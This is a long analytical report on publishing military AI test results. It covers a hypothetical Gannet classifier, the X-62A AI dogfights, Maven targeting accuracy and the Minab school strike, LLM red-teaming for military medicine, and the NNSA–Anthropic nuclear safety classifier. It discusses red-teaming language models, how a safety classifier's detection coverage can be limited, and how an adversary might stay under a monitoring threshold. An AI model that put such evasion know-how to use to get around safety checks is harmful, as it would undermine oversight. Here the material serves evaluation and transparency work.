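| Accuracy, precision and recall | No | They are the performance figures |
| Comparison of training and test data | In part | Overlap is safe to disclose, but gaps show where the model is least tested |
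| Shares of real and synthetic data | Usually | A high synthetic share may reveal a shortage of real images of a rival's equipment |
| Training schedule and version history | Mostly | Outsiders can see whether troops have the tested version |
| Plan for testing with users | Yes | The number and background of the operators reveal little about results |
| Safety strategy and statement on ethical principles | Yes | They cost little to publish, and also prove little |
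| Checks on simulations | Yes | The testing office already publishes these for other systems |
| Attacks tried | Types only | The successful ones are instructions for an enemy |
| Log of unexpected behavior | Totals only | A description of a fault could help someone trigger it |
| Monitoring plan | In part | An enemy who knew the alarm threshold could try to stay below it |
| Changes in performance since earlier tests | At most the direction | Exact changes, added to one leaked figure, would give away the rest |

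The hardest decisions concern data sources and coverage. Naming the sources would let independent experts judge whether the training data suit the mission. But if a source is a public image collection, an enemy could train its own classifier on the same pictures and use it to develop camouflage. Publishing the number of sources and the share that is public would give outsiders some information about quality without identifying the collections.

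Even disclosing the choice of metric can help an enemy. Under the guidebook, commanders should decide how to trade missed targets against false alarms. If a navy announced that it had tuned its classifier for recall, enemies would learn that it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer targets, and they might respond with cheap decoys. The navy could instead announce that commanders had agreed on the balance before training, which would show good practice without disclosing their decision.

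An invented entry for a ship classifier called Gannet shows what a careful summary might look like.

> Gannet version 3.2, which the navy plans to field, labels vessels in images from patrol aircraft as naval, cargo or fishing. The developer trained it on 210,000 images. The navy's independent test agency collected another 9,000, which the developer has not seen, and confirmed that no image appears in both sets. About 15 percent of the agency's images are synthetic. They cover seven of the nine conditions in the test plan, and the classified annex names the other two. The agency had the model retrained five times on the same data to measure how much the results varied. It tested the model alone, tested it again after the developer compressed it for the aircraft's computer, and then watched 18 ordinary operators use it on 24 flights. It also attempted evasion and tried to copy the model through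 repeated queries, but it did not test for poisoning because the developer did not supply complete training records. Testers logged 41 unexpected behaviors. The developer has corrected 29, and two of the remaining 12 are in the most serious category. Operators often accepted wrong labels without looking at the image. The annex, which the legislature's defense committees have received, contains the accuracy, precision and recall, the results by vessel type and weather, and the outcomes of the attacks. The verdict on the testing is "partly adequate" because of the two missing conditions and the missing poisoning test.

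The entry answers the four questions from the first section without giving a score. An enemy would learn that Gannet is untested in two conditions but not which ones, and the model might work well in both. The entry contains more about data and less about equipment than most public entries on conventional weapons.

The sentence about operators is the riskiest one to publish, because an enemy could learn from it that a ship that fools the software will often fool the crew too. The navy could move the sentence to the annex and write only that it had changed its training after the trial, which would be safer but less convincing.

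A navy that had barely tested Gannet could still invent the whole entry, but it would risk being caught. The developer's staff know whether they supplied their training records, 18 operators know whether the flights happened, and the committees can compare the public totals with the annex. If the navy said only that testing was "rigorous", none of these people would have anything specific to contradict.

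## AI dogfights in the X-62A test aircraft

The 2024 manual leaves out reinforcement learning, but AI agents trained that way had already flown a fighter jet against a human pilot in September 2023. The jet was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft and belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. When DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights on April 17, 2024, they published a good deal about safety but did not say who won.

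### From the simulator to the aircraft

DARPA's ACE program started in 2019. In August 2020 DARPA ran a contest in simulated F-16s between AI agents, programs that choose an aircraft's maneuvers. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five fights to none. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), those agents had not yet learned the rules that stop a pilot from breaking the jet. This probably made the winning margin larger.

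The agents taught themselves through "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Training rewarded good maneuvers and corrected bad ones, and developers added the jet's structural limits before any live flight. The teams then tested the agents with real aircraft hardware connected to the simulation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, describes this sequence as a rigorous build-up.

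Live flights began in December 2022 against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four developers that flew their own algorithms: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, saving a year or more. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the program manager, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations.

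In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. The AI agents progressed from defensive to offensive maneuvers and then to nose-to-nose passes. They started some fights at a disadvantage.

### What DARPA and the Air Force published

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) is a short notice without test figures. Kohler (2024) gave the Air Force's figures in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. A Defense Department update and a DARPA video added more information.

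| Subject | What officials published | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 21 between December 2022 and September 2023 | How many were dogfights |
| Software | More than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes, with nearly daily reprogramming | How many versions flew, and what prompted the changes |
| Closest approach | 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour | Whether that was each jet's speed or their combined closing speed |
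| Safety pilots | They could disengage the AI, and did not need to in the dogfights | Whether they had to on any other flight |
| Training rules | No violations | How often automatic limits stepped in |

Press accounts got some of these details wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine put all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the official total includes the dogfights. The magazine also gave the speed as Mach 2. For nose-to-nose passes, 1,200 miles per hour is more likely the closing speed, at which two jets cover 2,000 feet in just over a second. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 AI flight tests in December 2022 alone, but some involved agents from a second program, so subtracting 12 from 21 doesn't give the number of later ACE flights.

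The software figure is the most useful one for judging the testing. It shows that the team kept learning from its flights. Col. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said engineers could load changes while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in flight. But the team changed an average of roughly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even if they had, a fault that occurs in one flight in ten would have had an 11 percent chance of never appearing.

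Officers told reporters that the pilots on board never had to take over, a broader claim than Kohler's about the dogfights. The jet also had "safety trips", software limits meant to prevent collisions, dangerous maneuvers and forbidden weapon use, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. A record of no violations therefore doesn't show whether an agent kept running into those limits or never came near them. A count of the software's interventions would show this, and would reveal little about who won.

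Valpiani acknowledged in the video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. In its update, the Defense Department said the team's methods for testing compliance with safety and ethical rules were new and came before formal verification methods existed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the passage.

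### The missing score

When reporters asked for the result on April 19, officials cited "national security reasons" for declining to give a win-loss ratio, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Hefron also argued that the question of who won missed the point, because the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. That is a fair account of the test's purpose, but a result's irrelevance to that purpose isn't a reason to keep it secret.

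The security argument is stronger for some figures than for others. Wins and losses by starting position would show a rival where the agents are weak. A single total would reveal much less, though a country with a similar program could compare its own results with it. The War Zone noted reports that China's military has such a program.

The general outcome may already have been public. In December 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall described a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters and said, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test." It is unclear from DefenseScoop's quotation whether he meant the flights or the simulations. In the month of the announcement, Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told The War Zone that his company's AI pilot wins 99.9 percent of engagements, but he did not identify the opponents or the conditions.

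DARPA had also publicized its 5–0 win in 2020. When an agency releases its victories and classifies other results, readers may infer a defeat whenever it declines to comment. The agency could avoid this by deciding before a test which results it will release.

Hefron and Valpiani also withheld details that would have helped outsiders more than the score. They acknowledged gaps between simulation and flight, and Valpiani said that some of the agents' behavior differed from what the team had expected, but neither gave an example. Describing a fault in the simulator's model of the air, for instance, would have shown that the team checked its simulations against reality, and it would have been of little use to an enemy.

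### Safety results without combat results

Valpiani defined trust as compliance with the norms that human pilots follow in practice fights. He said the full test was whether an agent achieves its objectives in a dogfight while complying with those norms. Officials could publish the results on norms alone because they come from different measurements. Instruments record distance, altitude and the force on the airframe whether or not either jet gets into a position to shoot.

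Safety and combat performance are linked. An agent that always turned away from its opponent would have a perfect safety record but no military use. The nose-to-nose passes are some evidence that the X-62A agents did not do this, which makes their clean safety record more meaningful. Disclosing safety limits can also help an enemy. If a combat drone kept the altitude floor it had in training, an enemy who knew the floor could escape below it.

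A later experiment on the same aircraft produced a much fuller public record. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, described a safety filter that sits between whoever is flying and the jet's controls. The filter has a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and it continually calculates how close the jet would come to its limits if it started that turn now. Call that margin *h*. The command that reaches the aircraft is a blend:

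command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, the margin *h* is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. When β*h* falls to 0.5, the backup maneuver has 61 percent of the control. When *h* reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup maneuver has full control.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot stood in for an AI agent and tried to break the limits. In one test the filter had to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, and in another it had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet.

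The researchers reported success on all 14. They also published the curves, which show the measured force overshooting its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds with a slight delay. Readers can see that "success" allowed small violations and decide whether that matters. They can't do the same with the 2023 claim of no violations. Singletary and colleagues left out the exact design of the backup controller, but they had no opponent in the air and so no combat result to keep secret. Their results are evidence about the filter, but not about any AI pilot it might supervise.

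### When the developers help run the test

ACE's testers were partly separate from its developers. Companies and laboratories wrote the agents, while the Test Pilot School supplied the aircraft and its students played a major part in designing the tests. But the school was also DARPA's partner in the program, and the two were joint finalists for an aviation award, the Collier Trophy, for this work. The Air Force named its research laboratory, its test center, the school and DARPA as the government partners, none of which is an operational test agency.

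That is normal for research, and the pilots had strong reasons to take safety seriously, since two of them sat in a jet flown by software and another flew the F-16 in front of it. The team would have been unlikely to arrange nose-to-nose passes if it had doubted its safety checks.

The same reasoning gives no assurance about combat ability, because nobody's life depended on the agents winning. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists what the X-62A tests still lacked: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. The agents had not shown that they could find an enemy on their own. Neither DARPA's notice nor Kohler's announcement mentions these limits, and an independent tester would probably have opened with them. Kohler wrote that the program had proved aviation can use this kind of AI safely. The published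 evidence supports only the narrower claim that one team flew frequently changing agents for 21 flights without an accident, with people ready to switch them off.

### AI pilots since 2024

In May 2024 Secretary Kendall rode in the X-62A while the AI flew it. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) described the flight as partly a public statement of confidence in AI's role in air combat. The flight showed that Kendall trusted the safety pilots and the software with his life, but it added no data.

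Most later news about the aircraft has come from companies. Lockheed Martin tested an agent that evades missiles, and said its engineers could test updates "in hours", according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tried agents that used a live infrared sensor, which filled one of the gaps from 2023. The school also tested enhanced safety rules and installed an outside developer's agent, according to its release, reprinted as EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The company called the intercepts successful but published neither the number of attempts nor its definition of success, so readers cannot calculate a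 success rate.

The Air Force is also converting standard F-16s for AI agents under a project called VENOM. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that piloted flights and autonomy tests of those jets had begun by July.

The Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril. These semi-autonomous jets have no safety pilot and are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. On April 6, 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed after takeoff in the California desert. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, disclosed a mishap, no injuries and a pause in flying. Six weeks later, its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) added that the aircraft was a total loss and that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company had changed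 the software, and technical authorities had endorsed the fix after a joint review with the Air Force.

The fault in the YFQ-42 mishap was apparently in conventional control software, not in a machine-learning agent. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, said the autopilot had flown only about 43 times, compared with nearly 700,000 flights for the company's standard one. "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," he said. His account is more candid than anything officials published about the ACE flights, though the company has not explained why earlier checks missed the error.

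The Air Force ordered both companies' aircraft into production that June, four months ahead of schedule, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Neither aircraft had fired a missile yet. Anduril's YFQ-44A did so in July. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the missile was inert, the target was digital, and a human operator makes the decision to fire. The shot was evidence that the aircraft can release a missile on command, but not that it can hit a target. The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

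In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the maneuvers. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* lists six organizations that took part but gives no measure of how well the aircraft carried out the instructions.

Independent testers have begun collecting data on YFQ-44A ground operations. In a July exercise in Nevada, staff from the Air Force's operational test center observed airmen refueling, loading and relaunching the aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The published account describes what the airmen practiced but gives no turnaround times or failure counts.

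## Maven: accuracy figures for AI targeting

Officials kept the score of the X-62A's dogfights secret, but they have been more open about accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for finding and choosing targets. Those figures reached the public through officers' remarks and press reports, not a test report. The figures have mattered more since February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war on Iran, when two US missiles hit a school in the town of Minab. Military planners had put the school on a target list with Maven's help.

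### From an image to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video with computer vision, software that locates and labels things in images. Commanders now use its Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works.

The platform puts intelligence from many sources on one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. When a user selects a target, the software compares distance, time and fuel for the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user then sends the request up the chain of command, and after the strike the same screen shows the damage.

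Targets can come from existing intelligence databases as well as from images. Planners can load sites from these databases, and Maven helps them turn the sites into a proposed target list. Maven also includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, said that language models were speeding up the decisions around targets, not finding targets in images.

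She also said that every combatant command, the headquarters that direct American operations, has the platform. Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS called ten times what had been possible before Maven. War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data, counted 13,000 strikes over 38 days. There is no public figure for how many of those strikes Maven proposed. At that volume, one wrong target in every thousand strikes would mean 13 mistaken attacks.

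### The Army's trials

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, developed the platform with Palantir and other companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises also served as operational tests (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Soldiers worked through the whole process of finding and choosing targets, fired live rounds at practice targets, and gave developers feedback in 90-day cycles. The trials were realistic, but the corps was judging a system it had helped to build.

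In October 2021 Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, described the results of a recent test, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his account. Later figures appeared in a Bloomberg article, and *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeated them. War on the Rocks also attributes the later figures to the corps's evaluations.

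| | 2021 figures | 2024 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding targets in data covering a wide area | Identifying a tank in several kinds of image |
| People alone | About 85 percent | 84 percent |
| AI alone | 44 percent | About 60 percent |
| AI alone, in snow | Not reported | 30 percent |
| People guided by AI | Over 95 percent | Not reported |

The AI's rise from 44 to 60 percent is not clear evidence of progress, because the tasks were different and the measures probably were too. The magazine called the 2021 figure precision, while the 2024 figure seems to be recall, which does not count false alarms. War on the Rocks describes the 2024 figure as accuracy on "objects", so it may not be limited to tanks.

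Neither account reports the number of images, the software version, or whether the developers had seen the test data. The 2024 account also gives no figure for human analysts' accuracy in snow. Analysts may do badly there too, in which case the gap between them and the software could be smaller than it looks.

The 2021 figure for people guided by AI is closest to the way the Army uses Maven, but it depends heavily on the people. Suppose the software flags 100 objects, of which 44 are real targets. If the 95 percent figure is also precision, analysts who keep all 44 can accept only two of the 56 false alarms. If they accepted everything, their list would be 44 percent correct. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

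With AI, the 2021 test took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes. Army leaders have since hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a targeting cell of 20 people, the size Probasco describes, shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An accuracy result of 95 percent from a slower trial might not hold at that pace.

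The 2021 figures would be of little use to a rival because they are not broken down by weather, terrain or type of target. A rival might infer that more than half of the detections analysts check are false alarms, and put out cheap decoys to cause more.

The snow figure is more useful because an army could time its movements by it, though doing so would be risky. If each look at a tank had an independent 30 percent chance of success, three looks would find it 66 percent of the time. The real chance would probably be lower, since a tank that snow hides in one image will often be hidden in the next. The figure may also be out of date. According to Manson, when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 the models were not suited to snow or tanks, and developers retrained them overnight. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithms perform worse as the weather changed and had worked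 with developers to improve them.

The 2024 figures give citizens fairly good evidence of careful testing, because testers compared the software with people, tried it in bad weather and got a poor result that the public could read. They are weak evidence about Maven today because, as War on the Rocks pointed out, nobody outside the program can say whether the gap with human analysts has closed, widened or reversed.

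The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the military's mapping agency, took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. NGA wrote in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has helped commands by improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance," but it published no figures to support this. The models may have improved since 2024, or the agency may have compared them with people on easier objects. NGA has started a pilot program to accredit computer-vision models. It could publish how many models passed and failed without helping an enemy much.

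Accuracy figures from an American trial of Maven may not apply to the versions that allies use. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and Ukraine uses one that does not rely on the most sensitive American intelligence.

### An algorithm that was confidently wrong

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 talk by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, about an experimental program for recognizing missiles. The program's initial data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from a different sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time.

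Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence. Many recognition programs score each answer for how likely it is to be right. If the scores are reliable, answers that score 90 percent are right nine times in ten. This program's confidence stayed at about 90 percent while its accuracy fell to 25 percent. An operator who hid every detection scoring below 80 percent, expecting to remove the doubtful ones, would probably still have seen most of the wrong ones.

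Simpson blamed the failure on training with the wrong data. That is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once, so an outsider can't tell which change caused the failure. He did not say how many images the testers used, who ran the test or whether anyone fixed the fault.

A rival gained very little from this account. Simpson did not name the program or the missile, the program was experimental, and the article does not connect it with Maven. It is also well known that many recognition programs do badly on unfamiliar views. The public learned that testers had tried the program outside its training conditions and compared its confidence with its results. Leaving out the name made it safe to publish a very bad score, but Congress and the press cannot follow up because they don't know which program to ask about.

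### No entry in the testing office's report

The contents list of the DOT&E report for fiscal 2025 has an entry for another command-and-control system but none for Maven. Even an entry with a withheld result, like the one on the LRASM missile, would show that testers had something to withhold, which readers can't tell from a missing entry.

There are several possible explanations:

- Maven may not have been the kind of program that the office normally covers. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Maven Smart System to become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget, only in March 2026. Fiscal 2025 had ended five months earlier.
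- The office may have overseen Maven without having anything to report that year.
- The office may oversee some of Maven as a classified program. Kraus notes that the project's budget is classified.
- Another organization may have done the testing, as the 18th Airborne Corps did.
- Nobody independent may have tested the version in use.

The oversight list in the report's appendix is a better guide to which programs the office oversees than the entries are, because a program can be on the list without having an entry. But the public list omits classified programs, so the office may still oversee a program that is missing from it.

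The missing entry therefore means only that the office published no evaluation of Maven for outsiders to rely on. Maven may still have been tested, and it may have had faults. One line in the report, such as "DOT&E did not oversee Maven in fiscal 2025", would clear up most of the confusion and be of almost no use to an enemy. The office's next annual report, due by the end of January 2027, will cover the year that includes both Feinberg's order and the war.

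Maven has had at least one independent review. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA set out to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its work and fielded it to the military (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024). Their report, issued on February 10, 2026, 18 days before the Minab strike, is classified. The public listing, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, shows one recommendation, which is open and also classified.

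DoD OIG states on its website that there is no redacted version and directs readers to file a Freedom of Information Act request, which is how POGO obtained the F-35 report. A request may not work here because, according to Kraus, Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' requests for years, although it is unclear whether that exemption would cover an inspector general's report. The listing is still more useful than no entry, because a member of Congress can ask for the report by number.

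### The strike on Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, put the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Iranian state media's higher figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

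The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, satellite images showed that it had been walled off from the compound and had its own entrances, and by 2018 they showed a soccer pitch and painted walls. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. The site kept its old military classification, planners loaded it into Maven with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

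Officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry described several causes to Bloomberg. The intelligence was old, and the order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to finalize targets. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.

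CNN's account, as SAN summarizes it, differs. Three sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said this directly contributed to the strike on the school. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the databases but Maven's users did not see them. The remedies would differ, though, because software that doesn't pass on warnings needs a new function, while commanders who override them need more time or stricter rules. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources.

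Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence that its software caused the error, and that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said that since the strike the company has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that such a check was feasible, but they don't prove that the earlier version was defective, because the Pentagon may never have asked for the check.

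The Pentagon began its full investigation of the Iran school strike in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand on July 13. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released the report, and a spokesperson said the strike was still under investigation. That month, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

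### Questions that a public summary could have answered

None of the published accuracy figures would have revealed the error at Minab. They measure how well software or people recognize objects, but the database had the building's location right and its use wrong, so even perfect object recognition would not have corrected the record. A useful summary would have to cover every step from the database to the proposed target list, including the steps people carry out.

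The most relevant question is whether testers ever gave the system outdated records. They could have included sites that had changed use in a practice list, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and counted how many became proposed targets. The count would have to stay classified because an enemy could use it, but the government could safely publish that it ran the test and what kinds of outdated sites it included.

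A summary could also have stated who was responsible for checking whether the intelligence was current. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often understand it differently. If Maven did not check whether records were current, one public sentence would have made that clear to users who never see the contract. An enemy who read that sentence might keep decoys at abandoned bases, but could also think of doing so without reading it.

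The pace of the trials matters too. Before the war on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. A summary could have stated whether testers had tried the system with 1,000 targets in a day, and whether reviewers still caught planted errors at that speed, without revealing the exact number of minutes per target.

If CNN's sources are right, Congress would also want to know how users responded to warnings in trials. Publishing how often they overrode them would be embarrassing, but it would help an enemy very little unless the types of target were published too.

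These answers would each need a date and a version number. Developers updated Maven in 90-day cycles, and the Pentagon now wants new commercial language models in use within 30 days of their release, so an older summary may describe software that troops no longer use.

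## Language models tested for medicine and nuclear risk

An enemy could exploit almost any weakness that the Pentagon admitted in a language model used for targeting, but could do much less with the weaknesses of a chatbot for military hospitals. The Pentagon could therefore safely publish most of the results of a medical test. It announced such a test in January 2025 but published very little about what the testers found.

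### Eight hundred findings

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sponsored the test, which covered two possible uses of language models: summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran it with help from two Pentagon health organizations, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). The test used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a language model give bad answers.

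More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular models and reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. These figures come from the Pentagon's announcement, which OrangeSlices AI reprinted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

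The choice of testers was good because clinicians can tell when a summary has left out something that matters. But it is hard to say whether 800 findings, or about four per person, is a lot, because the announcement does not give the number of conversations. If each person held 20 conversations with the models, and no conversation produced more than one finding, the testers found a problem in about one conversation in five. If each held 200, the rate was about one in 50.

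It does not grade the findings by severity either. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, while one that gets a clinic's name wrong probably won't. Outsiders also don't know how many of the "potential" findings a second clinician confirmed, or how many people reported the same fault.

Bias is especially hard to establish from a single conversation. A tester might change a patient's sex in an otherwise identical note and get different advice, but language models often give different answers to the same question. The tester would have to run both versions many times to show that the patient's sex caused the difference.

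The announcement also doesn't name the models, so the comparison can't help a military hospital choose between them, and no company has to explain its model's faults. CDAO gave no reason for omitting the names, though the companies may have objected to being named. It could have labeled the models A, B and C and published the findings for each. If A had 100 findings and C had 500 from the same number of conversations, readers would at least know that the test could distinguish a better model from a worse one.

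Even a full set of red-team figures would not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to find failures. To measure that rate, CDAO would need a random sample of real notes, with clinicians checking each summary against the original. It would also need summaries written by doctors for comparison, since doctors leave things out too. The Army's trials of Maven included a comparison with people, which made the accuracy figures easier to interpret.

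Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department planned to build datasets for testing such models. These datasets may stay useful longer than the findings, since the three models are now at least two years old. The department could publish some of the questions as examples and hide the rest from developers. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires hidden test data, but not for generative AI.

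### A filter for nuclear questions

Testers of nuclear risk have a better reason for secrecy, because their questions can be as sensitive as the answers. A question about a particular step in building a bomb may reveal that the step is difficult. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, has the knowledge to write such questions and recognize a dangerous answer, while AI companies generally don't.

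In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most advanced, in a top secret environment. NNSA later tested the next version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had disclosed no findings by November 2024, according to Firstpost.

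In August 2025 Anthropic published results for a classifier, built on that work, that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier, then used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 artificial prompts, which the company used to protect its users' privacy.

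The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Readers can use these three figures to work out the mix of prompts, which Anthropic did not publish. The only mistakes were missed concerning prompts, so if *c* is the concerning share:

0.052 × *c* = 0.038, which gives *c* ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning and 81 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. "Zero false positives" is therefore based on only about 80 benign prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign prompt in 100 would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of the 80.

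A false positive rate of 1 percent would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false. A larger set of benign prompts would have measured this rate better, and Anthropic could have published the size of the set without revealing the prompts.

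Anthropic reported that, in live use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This resembles a blind test, but Anthropic didn't publish how many prompts they tried or how many were flagged, and the prompts were deliberately concerning.

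### What outsiders cannot check

The warning signs are not public. The prompts aren't either, so outsiders can't tell how well the dangerous ones were disguised. Anthropic acknowledged that its artificial prompts were clear examples and that real traffic was more complex. A competent spy, for example, would presumably phrase questions the way a student would.

The company also built the classifier and the test prompts from NNSA's material, and revised the classifier between rounds. It does not make clear whether the final figures come from new prompts. The test dataset was not independent by the standard of the Pentagon's manual, because the developers wrote it. NNSA's check on the labels still provides some assurance, since the agency knows the subject better than the company does and could have rejected the labels.

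The 94.8 percent detection rate applies only to conversations the classifier checks. Anthropic was running it experimentally on an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic. If it checked a tenth of the traffic, it would catch fewer than one in ten of the dangerous conversations.

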